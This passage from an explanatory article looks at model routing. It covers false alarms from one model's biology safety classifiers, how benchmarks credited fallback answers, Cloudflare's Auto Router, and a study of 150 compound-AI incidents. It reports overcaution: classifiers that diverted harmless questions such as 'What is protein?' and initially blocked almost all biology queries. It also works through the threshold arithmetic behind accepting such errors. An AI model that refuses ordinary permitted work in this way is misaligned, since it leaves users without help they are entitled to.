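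Visibility had a cost too. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and expected some harmless requests to trigger them. In the first days, even the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

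A simple calculation shows why a careful company might accept many such errors. Let f be the cost of a false alarm and H the cost of letting a harmful request through. If the fallback fully prevents the harm, the classifier should flag a request when its chance of being harmful exceeds

f / (f + H)

If H is 10,000 times f, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. Most of the requests just above that threshold would be harmless, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier. A classifier that separates harmless requests from dangerous ones more clearly reduces false alarms because fewer requests fall in the doubtful range.

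Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, two months after the launch, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it on newly created data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks had affected requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer, such as questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

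The fallback still affects specialists heavily. In August, Fable 5 was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Organisations doing such work can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

False alarms can also cost money. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. By September, it charged for these requests if they were blocked for biology, frontier LLM development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, while those blocked for cybersecurity remained free. Anthropic made the change to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and said that false alarms were rarest in the categories it charged for. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly flagged biology request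 of 100,000 tokens would cost $1, plus the price of the answer from Opus.

### Counting the fallback model's answers

The fallback made it harder to tell what a score for Fable 5 measured. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares how several evaluators dealt with this. It also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Evaluators who wanted to separate the two models' work had to search the logs.

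When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index on Fable before launch, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Those answers counted towards Fable's score of 64.9, the highest of any model and slightly above Opus 4.8's. The score is a fair guide to Fable's performance with the fallback on. It is less useful for comparing the two models, since tasks that Opus answered in both tests could add almost nothing to Fable's lead.

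Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable that included fallback answers from Opus and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the overall Vals index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and Fable's rank from second to 94th. If the two GPQA Diamond scores come from the same run, Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable.

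Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable handled alone from those in which safeguards diverted work to Opus. Fable passed 22.8% of the first group, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% in the second group and 22.0% overall. Fable reportedly refused about 35% of tasks, but these pass rates imply that only about 15% were diverted. The two figures probably count different things.

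Fable's scores on the tasks it completed alone come closest to measuring the model itself, but these tasks are not a random sample because the classifiers removed much of the biology and cybersecurity work. For a fair comparison, other models' scores have to come from the same tasks.

An operator who trains a router on past results must also choose whether to credit each answer to the model requested or the model that served it. Suppose Fable solves 90% of a company's biology questions, Opus solves 70%, and the classifier diverts half of the questions from Fable to Opus. If the operator credits every answer to the requested model, Fable's recorded success rate is 80%. That figure correctly predicts the success rate of calls to Fable under the current safeguards, but it is not the success rate of either model on its own. If a new classifier diverts 85% fewer questions, the recorded rate rises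 to 88.5%, although both models are unchanged. Bricken and colleagues recommend recording the model that served each answer. A router would also benefit from a record of the requested model.

### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced a commercial router on 30 September 2026. The router is part of AI Gateway, which gives customers access to models from many providers. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on the company's own network and weighs the expected quality of an answer against the cost of its tokens. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

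In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. If Opus costs 30 cents per task, the router saves $20 per 100 tasks but completes ten fewer successfully, so it is worth using if a successful task is worth less than $2. A meeting summary may well be worth less than that, but a repair to a payment system is unlikely to be.

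The comparison with Opus also doesn't show how much the classifier contributes. Suppose the cheap model costs almost nothing and scores 15 points lower than Opus. Sending a random third of the requests to Opus would then cost about a third as much as sending them all and score ten points lower, the same as the router. The router beats random choice only if the gap between the models is wider than 15 points.

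LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* shows why this baseline matters. It compared two of the company's own routers with a control that shuffled the choices while keeping the cost the same. A router based on the meaning of the request did significantly better than the control, but one that scored complexity by fixed rules did not. At savings of about 58%, the first router got 82 of 90 exact-match questions right and the second got 71. Cloudflare uses a trained classifier, which may do better than fixed rules, but a complexity score does not necessarily predict which model will succeed.

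### Remembering what is at stake

An easy request can still have high stakes. Deleting a folder is simple, but deleting the wrong one can be a disaster. Suppose a small model handles such a request correctly 97% of the time and a strong model 99%, and the strong model's extra cost is equivalent to 0.09 of an ordinary success. If a mistake does ordinary harm, the gain of 0.02 does not justify that cost. If a mistake is ten times as harmful, the gain is worth 0.2, so the router should choose the strong model.

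A router that assesses each request separately can misjudge the stakes during a long session, a concern practitioners raised about Auto Router. In an example LiteLLM gives from its own product, a user asks for a plan to redesign a component and then replies "Yes, go ahead". The second message looks trivial by itself but authorises substantial work. LiteLLM's LLM-based classifier can now read earlier turns, but its rule-based scorer still reads only the latest one.

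TrueFoundry, which sells a similar gateway, classifies every turn and can move a conversation to a higher tier of model but not to a lower one. This keeps the "Yes, go ahead" message from going to a weaker model if the request for a plan was rated highly enough. It does not help if the user first mentions the live customer database in a file that the classifier never reads.

A ratchet also keeps a session at the highest tier after a false alarm. If 2% of ordinary turns wrongly trigger that tier, about 45% of 30-turn sessions will reach it, which reduces the savings. An operator could instead record a task's stakes separately from its difficulty, lower the recorded stakes only when the task changes, and require an independent check before any irreversible action. Such a check would not depend on the router having chosen the right model.

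Storing the stakes would also help someone reviewing the session later, and so would recording what the router decided and what actually happened. TrueFoundry counts both the tier its classifier chose and the tier finally used. Such records matter most in services like Fugu that choose models for the customer.

### A study of 150 incidents

An individual product shows only a few kinds of failure. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) looked for patterns across 150 incidents in systems that combine models with search, tools and other components. They took 97 from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports covering 2024 and 2025.

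Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components and have a documented cause. It also had to affect users or trigger an alert to on-call staff. Two researchers classified the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation of text | 31 | Made-up content after poor search results |
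| Tools | 29 | Slow tool that holds up the system |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or loops |
| Connections between components | 24 | Data changed in conversion |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, but queries still used the old one. The search service still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the LLM wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. In another incident, a malformed reply from a tool set off a retry loop that cost $2,400 over a weekend.

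Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. This agrees with the experiments in which agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

Not every account is reliable. Paul and Nandy report that a system dropped 23% of its results because an equality test failed after a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs. Python and TypeScript normally store both values as the same number, so this difference could not have made the test fail.

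### Testing the remedies

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components, including a query router and an orchestrator. They inserted one fault for each of the 23 modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Components that a failure reached | 3.8 → 0.4 (−89%) |
| Separate resources for each component | Simultaneous requests affected | 78% → 28% (−64%) |
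| Quality checks between components | Silent failures caught | 73% |
| Checks on the meaning of outputs | Well-formed but wrong outputs caught | 81% |
| Typed data formats | Failures at connections | −92% |

The 89% figure refers to how far failures spread. It does not mean that 89% fewer tasks failed, because a breaker that contains a fault may still leave the user with only a fallback response. These breakers also monitored output quality, so the result may not apply to ordinary breakers that count only errors.

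Several features of the test favour the remedies. Paul and Nandy chose both the faults and the remedies from the same list of failure modes, whereas a live system also faces faults nobody expected. Each mode had one scenario, so rare failures counted as much as common ones. The margins of error, such as 4 points for the breakers, reflect variation between runs of one system, not differences between systems.

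The average time to recover fell from 28.7 minutes with only basic monitoring to 8.4 minutes with at least three remedies. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that retries with increasing waits would have been a stronger baseline. Even 28.7 minutes is far shorter than the days it took just to notice silent failures in the incidents, so the test seems to have made faults much easier to find than they were in practice.

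The remedies added fairly little overhead. Quality checks typically added 120 milliseconds per request, and separate resources raised peak memory use by 18%. But Paul and Nandy give no false-alarm rate for the checks, and a check that rejects many good results could do more harm than the failures it prevents.

### From incidents to failure rates

The collection of incidents contains 38 retrieval failures and 28 orchestration failures, but it does not include the number of systems or requests that could have failed, so the counts alone cannot show which component is less reliable. If the incidents came from 1,000 systems with a search service and 100 with an orchestrator, there would be 3.8 retrieval failures and 28 orchestration failures per 100 systems, and orchestration would be less reliable despite having fewer incidents.

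Even the ranking of the five categories is uncertain. If all five were equally common, a random sample of 150 incidents would produce differences at least this large almost half the time. The sample was also not random, because open-source projects publish their bugs more readily than companies do, and two of these projects, LangChain and LlamaIndex, account for a large part of the public reports.

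Requiring each incident to have a known cause and a visible effect also excluded every failure that nobody noticed. Silent failures are the most likely to be missed, so their true share may well be higher than 51%. Misrouting is especially easy to miss. Paul and Nandy do not include a wrong choice of model among their named failure modes. This could mean that such choices seldom cause incidents, or that people record them as bad answers.

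Individual cases are better evidence of what can happen, and of how people find out, than of how often routers fail. ChatGPT's outage shows that a router can fail while the product keeps running. OpenAI's later withdrawal of the router is better evidence about delay and cost than about accuracy.

The figures for Claude are rates, but they measure fallbacks rather than failures, and their units differ. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions, on about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks, and on almost all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. A long session has more chances to trigger a classifier than a single question, and the rate also depends on what users ask about. An operator has to count fallbacks in its own traffic to learn how often they will affect its users, then check a sample to estimate how many were false alarms.
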